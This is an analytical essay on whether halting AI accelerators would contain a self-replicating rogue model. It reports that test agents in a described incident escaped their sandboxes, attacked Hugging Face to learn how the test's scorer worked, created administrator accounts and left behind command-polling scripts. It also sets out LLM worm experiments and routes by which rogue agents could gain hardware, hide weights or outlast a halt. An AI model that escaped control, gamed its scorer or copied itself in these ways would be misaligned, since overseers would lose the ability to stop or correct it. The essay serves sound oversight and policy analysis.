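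The environment also made it easier for the worm to spread. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers describe this full connectivity as a worst case, since many companies divide their networks into sections. But they deliberately left out anything that would hide the worm, so it was less stealthy than a real attacker could make it.

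The most important qualification for an accelerator halt is that a shared GPU pool outside the test network did all the inference during the main runs, because the team had only 30 GPUs. The worm therefore never had to depend on GPUs it had captured. The researchers tested whether it could do so in a separate experiment on machines with GPUs attached, where it set up a working model and launched a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts. The 62% spread was measured in the main runs, not in that experiment. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting from a single GPU machine might have spread more slowly than theirs.

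Halting every GPU the worm could use would have stopped its reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that the worm survives the loss of any subset of its machines, but this isn't true of a subset that includes every machine with a GPU. The agents on the remaining machines would still be installed but would receive no further instructions. They could start again when a GPU came back.

Disabling every GPU might be difficult. One of the two types in the pool was the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card with enough memory for the whole model. A halt that applied only to datacentres would miss such a card in an engineer's office, and the agents would then send all their requests to it. One card serving 20 machines would be slow, particularly since each target took hundreds of calls to the model. This worm did not try to run its model on a server's ordinary processors, but a future version could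 if the server had plenty of memory.

### Spreading between devices without accelerators

Zhou and Freeman's other experiments concerned devices that a datacentre halt could not reach. The first tested whether a model could be installed on them. Televisions, laptops, small circuit boards and other such devices have different chips and software, so getting a model to run on an unfamiliar one takes many small decisions about versions and error messages. A 9-billion-parameter model managed it on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small Nvidia board to a Mac and a gaming PC. An ordinary worm, by contrast, can only install itself on the kinds of device its author planned for.

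They then tested the whole process on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, behind a firewall. A worm started on one computer with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. According to Nolan, no other open-weight model in the test completed every step.

Even at 4 bits each, GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters would fill the entire memory of 95 of the TV boxes. The model that ran on the boxes has 26 billion parameters, and models in that size range could not complete the spreading test. So no model has yet both completed the spreading test and run on the boxes, and Zhou and Freeman write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

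Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. Nolan quotes him complaining that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed.

The objection about passwords is the most serious, because the experiment left out the step that protects most devices. Zhou and Freeman concede this, and Saxton notes that they therefore treat their results as an upper bound. The objection that the models were told to spread matters less, since a criminal would give them the same instructions. Zhou and Freeman claim in their title only that models "may be capable" of this, and they write in the text that small models cannot yet do it. Kurtzer is right that the evidence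 covers the parts of the process but not the whole process. The experiment could not show how many real devices are as open as the test machines.

According to 爱范儿, Zhou and Freeman's prediction that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 assumes that small models will keep gaining 13.7 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. That index measures general ability, which the Palisade results suggest is an unreliable guide to success at this task. Small models might succeed earlier than their general scores suggest, or match GLM-5.2's score and still fail at long installations.

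A more recent test, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), also found a difference by size. Researchers asked models to write a program that copies itself, and the copy of its copy had to work too. Five frontier models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded. They concluded that models small enough for people to run on their own computers cannot yet do this.

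That conclusion is a little too strong. Both successful open-weight models would fit on a gaming card at 4 bits, but the researchers used them through an online service. The models they ran themselves were all quantized to 4 bits, and many were smaller or older, so the failures could be due to size, age or quantization. Writing a self-copying program also differs from spreading between machines, which involves overcoming security and setting up unfamiliar devices.

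An accelerator halt would not have prevented a model from running on the kind of device these experiments imitated. It could have interrupted GLM-5.2, which people normally run on accelerators, but an ordinary server with 512 GB of memory could also hold that model. If a model small enough to run on a TV box learns to do what GLM-5.2 did, a halt will not stop it, because it will not need accelerators.

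### How fast the copies could multiply

Zhou and Freeman expect a self-copying model on cheap devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". If the doubling time is T days, the number of copies after t days is:

copies = starting copies × 2^(t ÷ T)

A doubling time of "days" could mean very different rates of growth. One copy would become about 33,000 in a month if the number doubled every two days, but only 32 if it doubled every six. Even the faster rate is slow for a worm, since WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

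Hardware speed sets a minimum doubling time. A group of 15 TV boxes that generates 0.39 tokens a second produces about 34,000 tokens a day. To double in three days, it would have to find, break into and set up 15 new boxes using about 100,000 tokens, or 6,700 per box, including failed attempts. That might be enough if the boxes have no password and are all alike. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If each box took 300 calls of 100 tokens, the group would need 21 hours per box and 13 days to double, not counting the time to read input. Working on several boxes at once would shorten the doubling time.

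A constant doubling time also assumes that every new copy makes copies at the same rate as the first. That requires vulnerable devices to remain easy to find, but they become scarcer as the worm infects them, and the easiest go first. In the Toronto experiment, the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line rather than doubling at regular intervals. It reached half the network after about five days, then grew more slowly because mostly difficult targets remained. This is weak evidence about the internet, because a worm quickly runs short of targets in a network of 33 machines. The internet has far more devices, though the vulnerable ones are also further apart.

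However, later copies could do better than earlier ones. When small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm that learned this way would spread faster for a while, at least on familiar kinds of device.

The copies also have to last. If their number would double every three days with no losses, the population grows only if a copy survives for more than 4.3 days on average. Owners who switch off a television at the wall shorten that average just as security companies do, and a copy that runs on 15 boxes has 15 chances of being interrupted this way.

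A model could spread much faster on machines with accelerators than on those without. Each of Palisade's three copies on rented servers took less than an hour, so a worm that found enough vulnerable GPU servers could double its number of copies many times in a day. Halting all accelerators would leave only the slower spread on other machines.

The slow kind also adds little computing power. After a month of doubling every three days, one group of TV boxes would have become 1,024 groups with more than 15,000 boxes. If each group worked on one text, together they would generate about 400 tokens a second. The server described earlier, with four AMD accelerators, generated more than three times as many tokens a second using a larger model.

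## What a datacentre halt would stop and what it would leave running

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching off a dangerous system works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines involved, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. In situation A, the developer can reach every machine that has the weights, so the main difficulty is noticing the danger in time. In situations B and C, some of the machines may be out of reach.

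### Situation A: the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a well-documented example of situation A. It grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. About 1,200 found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

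All these agents were OpenAI's own test runs. Their commands reached Hugging Face through the package store and a hijacked sandbox at Modal, a cloud company, but the model that wrote the commands stayed with OpenAI. On 19 July, agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, this part ran virtual machines and was separate from the GPU clusters with access to weights. Halting OpenAI's accelerators would therefore have stopped all the agents.

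At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, because they had not been discussing a time when many of their budgets would run out. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the attack had found little that would help fool the scorer. The remaining agents continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out and contacted Modal to close off the sandbox. This ended the intrusion, although the model could still compute.

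OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week later. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the order in which it then shut things down:

- On 19 and 20 July, after a security alert, staff stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.
- By 23 July, they had reported all work with that family of research models shut down and had locked the weights.
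- On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model, and did the same for models derived from it.
- On 29 July, staff shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family. It had been getting little traffic, and they had missed it.

An earlier chance to stop came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, so a faster way to halt the accelerators would have made no difference that day.

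A halt would also have left behind the programs that the agents had installed. On Hugging Face's servers, for example, they ran a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The script needed no accelerator, so it could have kept checking until somebody removed it, although the stopped model would have sent no new commands. A different model could also use what the agents had left behind, even if they were no longer running. On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's unreleased models regained administrator access with key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store.

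### Situation B: copies on other people's accelerators

The main difficulty with copies on other people's accelerators is finding them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the ability to track down the hardware a rogue AI is running on as one of the requirements for an emergency shutdown. A blanket halt avoids the search because it stops every accelerator in a country, including the few running the rogue model, but everyone else in the country also loses the use of their accelerators.

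*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an international AI agreement, considers a complete shutdown reliable for facilities the authorities know about, even when monitoring leaves some doubt about what the chips are doing. The scheme monitors each chip individually, so it doesn't become weaker when a dangerous activity needs fewer chips. But hidden facilities become harder to find as they get smaller, and the study concludes that finding them eventually becomes intractable.

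A copy that the halt misses keeps running at full speed, since it still has an accelerator, and it may be able to make new copies. Suppose a rogue model is running on 50 servers with unrelated operators, and the halt has an independent 95% chance of reaching each one. The chance that it reaches all 50 is 8%, rising to 61% if the chance per server is 99%. The real chances would not be independent, because a government that refused to take part would leave every server on its territory running. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped AI might seek refuge in the datacentre of such a state.

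### Situation C: home computers and ordinary servers

Copies on home computers keep running during a datacentre halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* predicts that a system spread widely across personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one in a datacentre. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves general-purpose chips out of its scheme because they lack built-in security.

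The halt can still weaken these copies indirectly. Some may have been sending their hardest problems to a larger copy on an accelerator, and they lose that help. The copies also lose access to any website or service that runs on the disabled machines. The most capable model may have no copies in situation C, because it doesn't fit on a home computer.

Whether ordinary servers keep running depends on how the operators carry out the halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares unplugging a whole datacentre with unplugging only its AI chips. Unplugging the whole datacentre also stops any important non-AI computing there, so the report advises against housing such computing with AI chips. But cutting all the power has an advantage against a rogue model, because a server with a terabyte of ordinary memory can run a large model slowly and would continue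 to do so if the operators disabled only the datacentre's accelerators.

### Agents that call a commercial model

Some agents have no weights of their own to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes agents built on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work as a long-running assistant. The program sends text to a commercial model over the internet and acts on the reply. One such agent differs from another only in a few text files, about 50 KB in all, which hold things like its personality and notes.

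An agent like this can easily copy itself by renting a server, downloading the free program, copying its text files across and starting the new agent. Current models can do all of this. A terabyte of weights is 20 million times larger than those text files. The agent also has to pay for the server and the model, though some hosting is free, according to the essay. Many experiments with agents that earn their own money have failed, but some have worked.

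If the commercial models stop, all these agents lose their reasoning at once. The OpenClaw program keeps going because it runs on an ordinary web server, but every request it sends to the model fails. Without a model, the agent can't work out a way around this. It can only follow a fallback that somebody, or the agent itself, wrote into the program beforehand, which could be as simple as a list of other models to try.

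One entry on that list could be a model on an ordinary computer. The cheap servers that these agents rent usually have too little memory to run a good model, so the program would need to reach a home computer or a larger server elsewhere. When the essay appeared, only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long periods. According to the essay, open-weight models would become good enough too, and an agent that used one on hard-to-trace hosting would be very difficult to shut down.

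A halt would stop agents that still depend on a commercial service, but it would also disrupt other customers. The provider could avoid this by refusing only the agents' requests, or the hosting company could close only their servers. Either company would first have to recognise the agents, which can disguise their requests or move to another provider, whereas a halt works even if nobody has identified them. When the halt ends, the program's next request goes through and the agent resumes from its notes, unless the provider has used the interval to identify and block it.

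### How much output would remain

The amount of text that a rogue model can produce depends on how many copies are running and how fast each one writes:

total output = number of copies × tokens per second per copy

In an illustration with invented numbers, 100,000 copies run on accelerators at 50 tokens a second before the halt. Afterwards, 10,000 copies are left on home machines at 5 tokens a second.

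| | Copies | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second | Tasks of 50,000 tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 100,000 | 50 | 5,000,000 | 8,640,000 |
| After the halt | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 86,400 |

The halt has removed 99% of the output, because a tenth as many copies are running, each at a tenth of the speed. Either factor could be very different in practice. If the surviving machines were good gaming PCs running a small model at 50 tokens a second, 10% of the output would remain. If only 500 copies survived at 5 tokens a second, 0.05% would remain.

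Output also doesn't measure quality. If output fell to 1% of its earlier level, and the original model completed 60% of its tasks while the version on home machines completed 20%, the number of completed tasks would fall to a third of 1% of what it was. The number would fall to zero for tasks that the smaller model can't do at all, however many copies were left.

Whether the remaining 1% is dangerous depends on the task. Ten thousand copies is about 14 times the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, but each would need 2 hours and 47 minutes to write 50,000 tokens, compared with 17 minutes before the halt. Speed matters in an attack on a defended system. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to get from one compromised process at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters of its servers. At a tenth of the speed, that would have taken more than five days, and Hugging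 Face had shut the agents out within two days of their first command there. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the agents spent some of those 13 hours waiting for servers to respond. Slowness would matter less in email fraud, where victims may take hours to reply anyway.

### The hardware outside a halt

The number of datacentre accelerators is much better known than the number of other machines that could run a model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold accelerators equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so halting every accelerator they used would have affected less than a quarter of those in operation.

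The stock is much larger now. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. If that rate continued, the equivalent of about 53 million H100s would be in operation by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only dedicated accelerators from the largest designers and leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, so the number of gaming cards that could run a capable model has to be assumed. Suppose there are one million cards worldwide as fast as the RTX 5090. Each has about half the memory bandwidth of an H100, so together they would match half a million H100s at writing text for one user. That is about 3% of the accelerators operating at the end of 2025, or 1% of the number projected for a year later. With ten million cards, the shares would be 31% and 9%. These shares are rough because Epoch AI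 converts chips into H100s by computing power rather than memory bandwidth.

A rogue model would not need most of these cards. If each card ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 66 tokens a second, half the theoretical limit, 76,000 cards would match the 5 million tokens a second of the fleet in the illustration. There is so much hardware that the number of machines in existence matters less than how many the model can get onto and stay on without their owners noticing.

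The next table compares 10,000 machines of three kinds, using speeds from earlier sections. The accelerator servers have four AMD MI250s each and handle 64 requests at once.

| Machines that the halt misses | Model | Total tokens per second | Share of the original 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 gaming PCs with an RTX 5090 | 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 660,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 ordinary servers with two Xeon processors | DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | 150,000 | 3% |
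| 10,000 accelerator servers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13,270,000 | 265% |

The ordinary servers are the slowest, but they run a much larger model than the gaming PCs. High-memory Apple desktops would fall in between. Neither kind of computer appears in Epoch AI's counts, so 10,000 is again an assumption.

The accelerators that a halt misses could be more useful to a rogue model than all the home computers it can reach. About 3,800 of the AMD servers, containing 15,000 MI250 accelerators, could produce as much text as the whole fleet did before the halt. Those accelerators equal 0.1% of the number of H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025, and their share of computing power is smaller still because an H100 is faster than an MI250. A halt that reached 99.9% of the world's accelerators could therefore, in principle, leave enough running for the fleet to recover completely. The model would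 still have to get control of the remaining accelerators, and their owners would probably notice if it took many of them. Even so, including one large datacentre abroad in the halt would be a higher priority than dealing with gaming PCs.

### Whether the survivors could grow again

Any copies left after a halt might try to acquire more hardware. In 2024 METR analysed how a population of rogue agents might grow. It found no decisive barrier to the population reaching a large scale, arguing that each obstacle has a plausible way around it. Agents could earn money through fraud or by doing online work more cheaply than people. They could rent servers from companies that barely check their customers' identities, set up front companies to buy accelerators, or pay people to buy gaming cards in shops. They could also divide into hundreds of small groups with separate hosting and finances, so that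 a single raid would not shut them all down.

Some criminal networks have survived coordinated attacks. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021 authorities in eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

Critics of this view think that governments and companies could shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply. Crimes such as fraud are hard to prevent, but it is easier to stop the agents from spending the proceeds on computing. The agents would also become easier to find as they did more, because every purchase and attack leaves traces. Even if they escaped detection, they would compete with companies that have far more accelerators and can buy them openly. These critics think a rogue population might survive but would stay small compared with the legitimate AI industry.

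Both sides could be right, because a rogue model needs far less hardware to keep running than to compete with the largest companies. A few hundred hidden servers, a negligible share of the world's computing capacity, might be enough. The disagreement matters most for models that could do great harm with little hardware, since a model that needed millions of accelerators to be dangerous would be much easier to contain.

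An accelerator halt closes most of the rental market, so even a rogue model with plenty of money would find few accelerators to rent and would have to buy gaming cards or use ordinary servers. That supports the critics. But the halt also stops the legitimate AI systems that were supposed to outcompete the rogue model, so while it lasts, a few thousand copies of that model on home machines might face very little competition from other AI.

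More recent evidence suggests that the critics were right about the models of early 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises an assessment that METR carried out with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, using each company's most capable internal model. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against active attempts to shut them down. The companies have since built stronger models. The Hugging Face attack, which came only months later, doesn't contradict the finding, because the agents lost their access as soon as Hugging Face revoked it.

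### Weights that wait

A halt does not change weights stored on a disk, so they are as dangerous after a year in storage as they were before.

A stored model isn't running, so it can't plan or watch for an opportunity. Something else has to start it, such as a person or a small program on an ordinary computer that checks once an hour whether an accelerator has become available. The script at Hugging Face that looked for commands every five seconds was hardly more complicated. If the model had also saved notes on its work, the new copy could read them and continue. OpenAI's agents did something similar while they were running. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger remaining budget and went on to direct hundreds of others.

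*If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI smarter than humans would have a strong incentive to hide its intentions until it could escape. Meanwhile, it would look like a normal commercial service, so nobody would have a reason to order a halt. The argument assumes a model far more capable and strategic than the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which filled a message board with their plans. Their reasoning was also readable, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's monitors were not running on those tests.

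Even a careful developer can overlook a stored or rarely used copy of a model. OpenAI missed one checkpoint on its own systems until 29 July, even though it had good reason to look. Searching other people's computers would be much harder.

### When the halt ends

Companies, hospitals and governments use services that depend on accelerators, so a general halt could not last indefinitely. The longer it lasted, the more pressure there would be to lift it, including from owners who believed, perhaps correctly, that their machines were not running the rogue model.

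In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI overloaded the package store that they were using to exchange messages. On 5 July the company took the store offline and paused some tests while it investigated. It replaced the store with a clean version, which erased the messages, and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. These changes fixed the part of the problem OpenAI understood, but when the tests resumed on 7 July, they ran the same model on the same kind of task. By the next day, agents had found another flaw, regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

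A general halt could end in the same way on a larger scale, because many servers start their usual programs automatically when the power returns. If one of those programs is a rogue copy in situation B, it will start again with the rest, and the halt will only have delayed it. To prevent this, operators would have to check what each machine was about to run before letting it restart, which would take far longer than switching everything back on.

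OpenAI took a more gradual approach after the Hugging Face incident. In late August it said research was slowly resuming under new controls, but some work was still waiting for further upgrades and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. It moved the weights of the affected models to restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. It could do so because it knew what the workloads were and owned the machines. A government lifting a national halt would deal with thousands of owners, many of whom would not know what their customers had been running.

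A halt gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses that the model exploited. A stored copy doesn't improve during the halt, so its old methods could fail when it restarts. A copy still running on a home computer could look for new methods during the halt, but much more slowly than before.

### Defenders without AI

The people trying to contain a rogue model increasingly rely on AI themselves, and a halt would take it away from them. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's security team had to analyse about 17,600 logged events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the team first tried Anthropic's Claude models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware to reconstruct what had happened. If that hardware had been subject to a halt, they would have had to do the work by hand or wait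 for a much slower machine to do it.

METR's investigators depended on AI even more. They had only six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI eventually raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute. METR considered an investigation like this completely infeasible in that time without AI.

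If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol could read all of them once in about ten minutes at the maximum rate. The fastest Xeon server described earlier, reading 540 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, would need 12 weeks. A thousand such servers would need two hours, and defenders can use ordinary servers openly, which a rogue model can't. But somebody would have to install a suitable model on them before the emergency, and the investigators would be using a weaker model than usual.

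The halt could therefore strengthen the rogue model relative to defenders, the opposite of what its planners intended. In the illustration, the rogue model loses 99% of its output. If defenders lose all their AI output, security teams would have to counter the remaining 1% at human speed. Before the halt, those teams might have had far more AI output than the rogue model.

Exempting a few datacentres would solve much of this. One in a thousand of the accelerators operating at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to 16,000 H100s, more than enough to run thousands of copies of a model that reads logs and looks for security flaws. The exempt sites would need very strong protection because they would be the most valuable targets left for a rogue model. Defenders would also have to trust the model they ran there. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled its investigators, because the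 model had taken part in the attack they were investigating. If an exempt datacentre ran a copy or close relative of the rogue model, it could undo much of what the halt had achieved.

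## Whether a halt does more against new training

People who favour halting AI development often argue that a halt does more to prevent new models than to contain existing ones. The precise claim is that a halt reduces the ability to train a new frontier model by a larger factor than it reduces the ability to run an existing one.

Accelerators that a halt misses are much less useful for training if they are scattered. Suppose a halt misses 4,000 accelerators in 1,000 separate servers. They can still run 1,000 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at full speed, but they could pre-train that model in a month only if they were linked together in one building.

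### Why large training runs are exposed

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how developers divide a training run among many chips. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the same batch of text. Each group calculates a correction for every parameter using only its own part of the text. The software then averages the corrections from all the groups and applies the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical. No group can start on the next batch until it has the average.

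For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one set of corrections is 671 billion numbers, or 2.7 TB at 32 bits each. V3's training took about 235,000 updates, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 gigabits per second as a standard speed in modern datacentres, which is more than 6,000 times faster. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything.

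Frontier training runs also occupy many chips for a long time. Seferis and Fist put the typical length at about 100 days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for two years. The run would draw an average of 32 megawatts, the same as 26,000 homes. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 146,000 H100s and more than 230 megawatts. Satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. Under the same assumptions, a server with four H100s draws about 6.5 kilowatts including cooling, so it is far easier to hide.

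Smaller training runs are less visible. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August. Marin planned to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V4-Flash's pre-training, over about three months. The run uses 11 Nvidia rack systems with 72 accelerators each. If these draw as much power per chip as the similar Nvidia servers that Parshall describes, the run needs about 1.5 megawatts. Marin publishes its training records during the run, but a secretive developer could hide the same equipment in an ordinary datacentre.

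A halt interrupts a training run without destroying much of the work. Developers regularly save checkpoints because hardware often fails. Rahman cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3.1 405B, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. After a halt, the developer reloads the last checkpoint and continues, so a two-week halt delays the new model by about two weeks. Seferis and Fist point out that a developer can continue from a checkpoint with a different cloud company, so a halt that covers only some companies might just move the run to another.

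A checkpoint from late in a run is also a working model. If somebody copies it before the halt, they can run it on far less hardware than its training required.

### The case for acting on training

The most detailed case for halting training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods could cause human extinction. Its paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* distinguishes restrictions on training, inference and post-training (further training after pre-training). According to the paper, if a dangerous model already exists, authorities would have to focus on inference, and restrictions on training would matter less.

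*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for governments to act before such a model exists. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

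Scher and colleagues think that governments could enforce a halt to new training because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Restricting inference would require more invasive controls. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument for general readers and adds that enforcement will be easier the sooner governments act. Only a few manufacturers made suitable chips in 2025, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sold some of the key technology for making them.

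There is less agreement about how large a training run governments should allow. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. V4-Flash's pre-training would have exceeded only the lowest limit, which Scher and colleagues themselves proposed. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

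Inspectors could block training on a group of chips while allowing inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tightly limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. A connection of 10 megabits per second could carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, but would need 25 days to send one set of training updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. This limit would not hinder a rogue model already running on those chips, because the commands it sends are text and would fit within the limit.

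### Training over the internet

The case for controlling training depends on developers needing many closely linked chips, but newer methods need much less communication. One of these, called DiLoCo, dates from 2023 and works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy separately for a number of steps, using different text.
3. Each site calculates how much every parameter has changed and sends those changes to the others.
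4. All the sites apply the average change and start again from the same model.

The sites can also compress what they send. The largest published result of this approach is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each site trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each. Each site also kept a record of what it had left out and added most of that to the next round. Compression cut the data in each exchange by a factor of 146, and exchanging only every 30 steps cut the total by another factor of 30.

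The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that the training used about 160 chips, whereas frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands. Rahman estimates that it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of V4-Flash's pre-training and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

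An accelerator halt would have stopped the training of Covenant-72B, because each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 datacentre accelerators. Parshall equates eight B200s with about 18 H100s, so each site would also have exceeded the size that MIRI's agreement allows outside monitored facilities.

A later project on the same network needed even less communication. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026. Participants separately trained the current best model, and whenever one produced a measurably better version, the others could continue from it. The final model has only 8.6 billion parameters but averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, ahead of Covenant-72B's 57.6%. The developers do not say whether the training text included test questions, so the difference may exaggerate the improvement. The network also has a plan for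 a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

Consumer hardware can also contribute to training. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a volunteer project that finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, whereas a server with eight V100s would have needed over three months. In another public run, participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model split by layers across their machines. Splitting a model this way becomes more efficient as its layers get wider, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer but only doubles the data that one machine sends to the next.

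Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so by 2030, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough computers. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run could use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-4.

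Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated what a determined developer could do with more money by training across small sites joined by ordinary 100-megabit connections. Each site would have no more computing power than 16 H100s, and the training run could last up to two years. The table compares Rahman's results with what the same chips could do in one place, using Parshall's estimate that 10²⁷ FLOP would take 20,000 H100s two years. The figures for scattered sites are the amount of efficient, centralised training that would produce an equally good model.

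| Sites | Accelerators | In one place, FLOP | Scattered, equivalent FLOP | Reduction | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 times | $1.6 million |
| 34 | 544 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | $31 million |
| 101 | 1,616 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 10 times | $91 million |
| 4,706 | 75,296 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 180 times | $3.8 billion |

Scattering the chips hardly matters for the smallest run, but it makes the largest one 180 times less effective. This is mainly because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and because each site has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient. With 34 sites, the drift leaves 37% of the computation's value, and the smaller model leaves 63% of that. In the largest run, the chips also spend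 much of their time waiting for data.

The 180-fold reduction is uncertain. Rahman based the simulation on experiments with at most 16 copies and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman also considers the penalty for small models too harsh in milder cases, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheap to run. Without that penalty, the reduction for the largest run would be about 38-fold.

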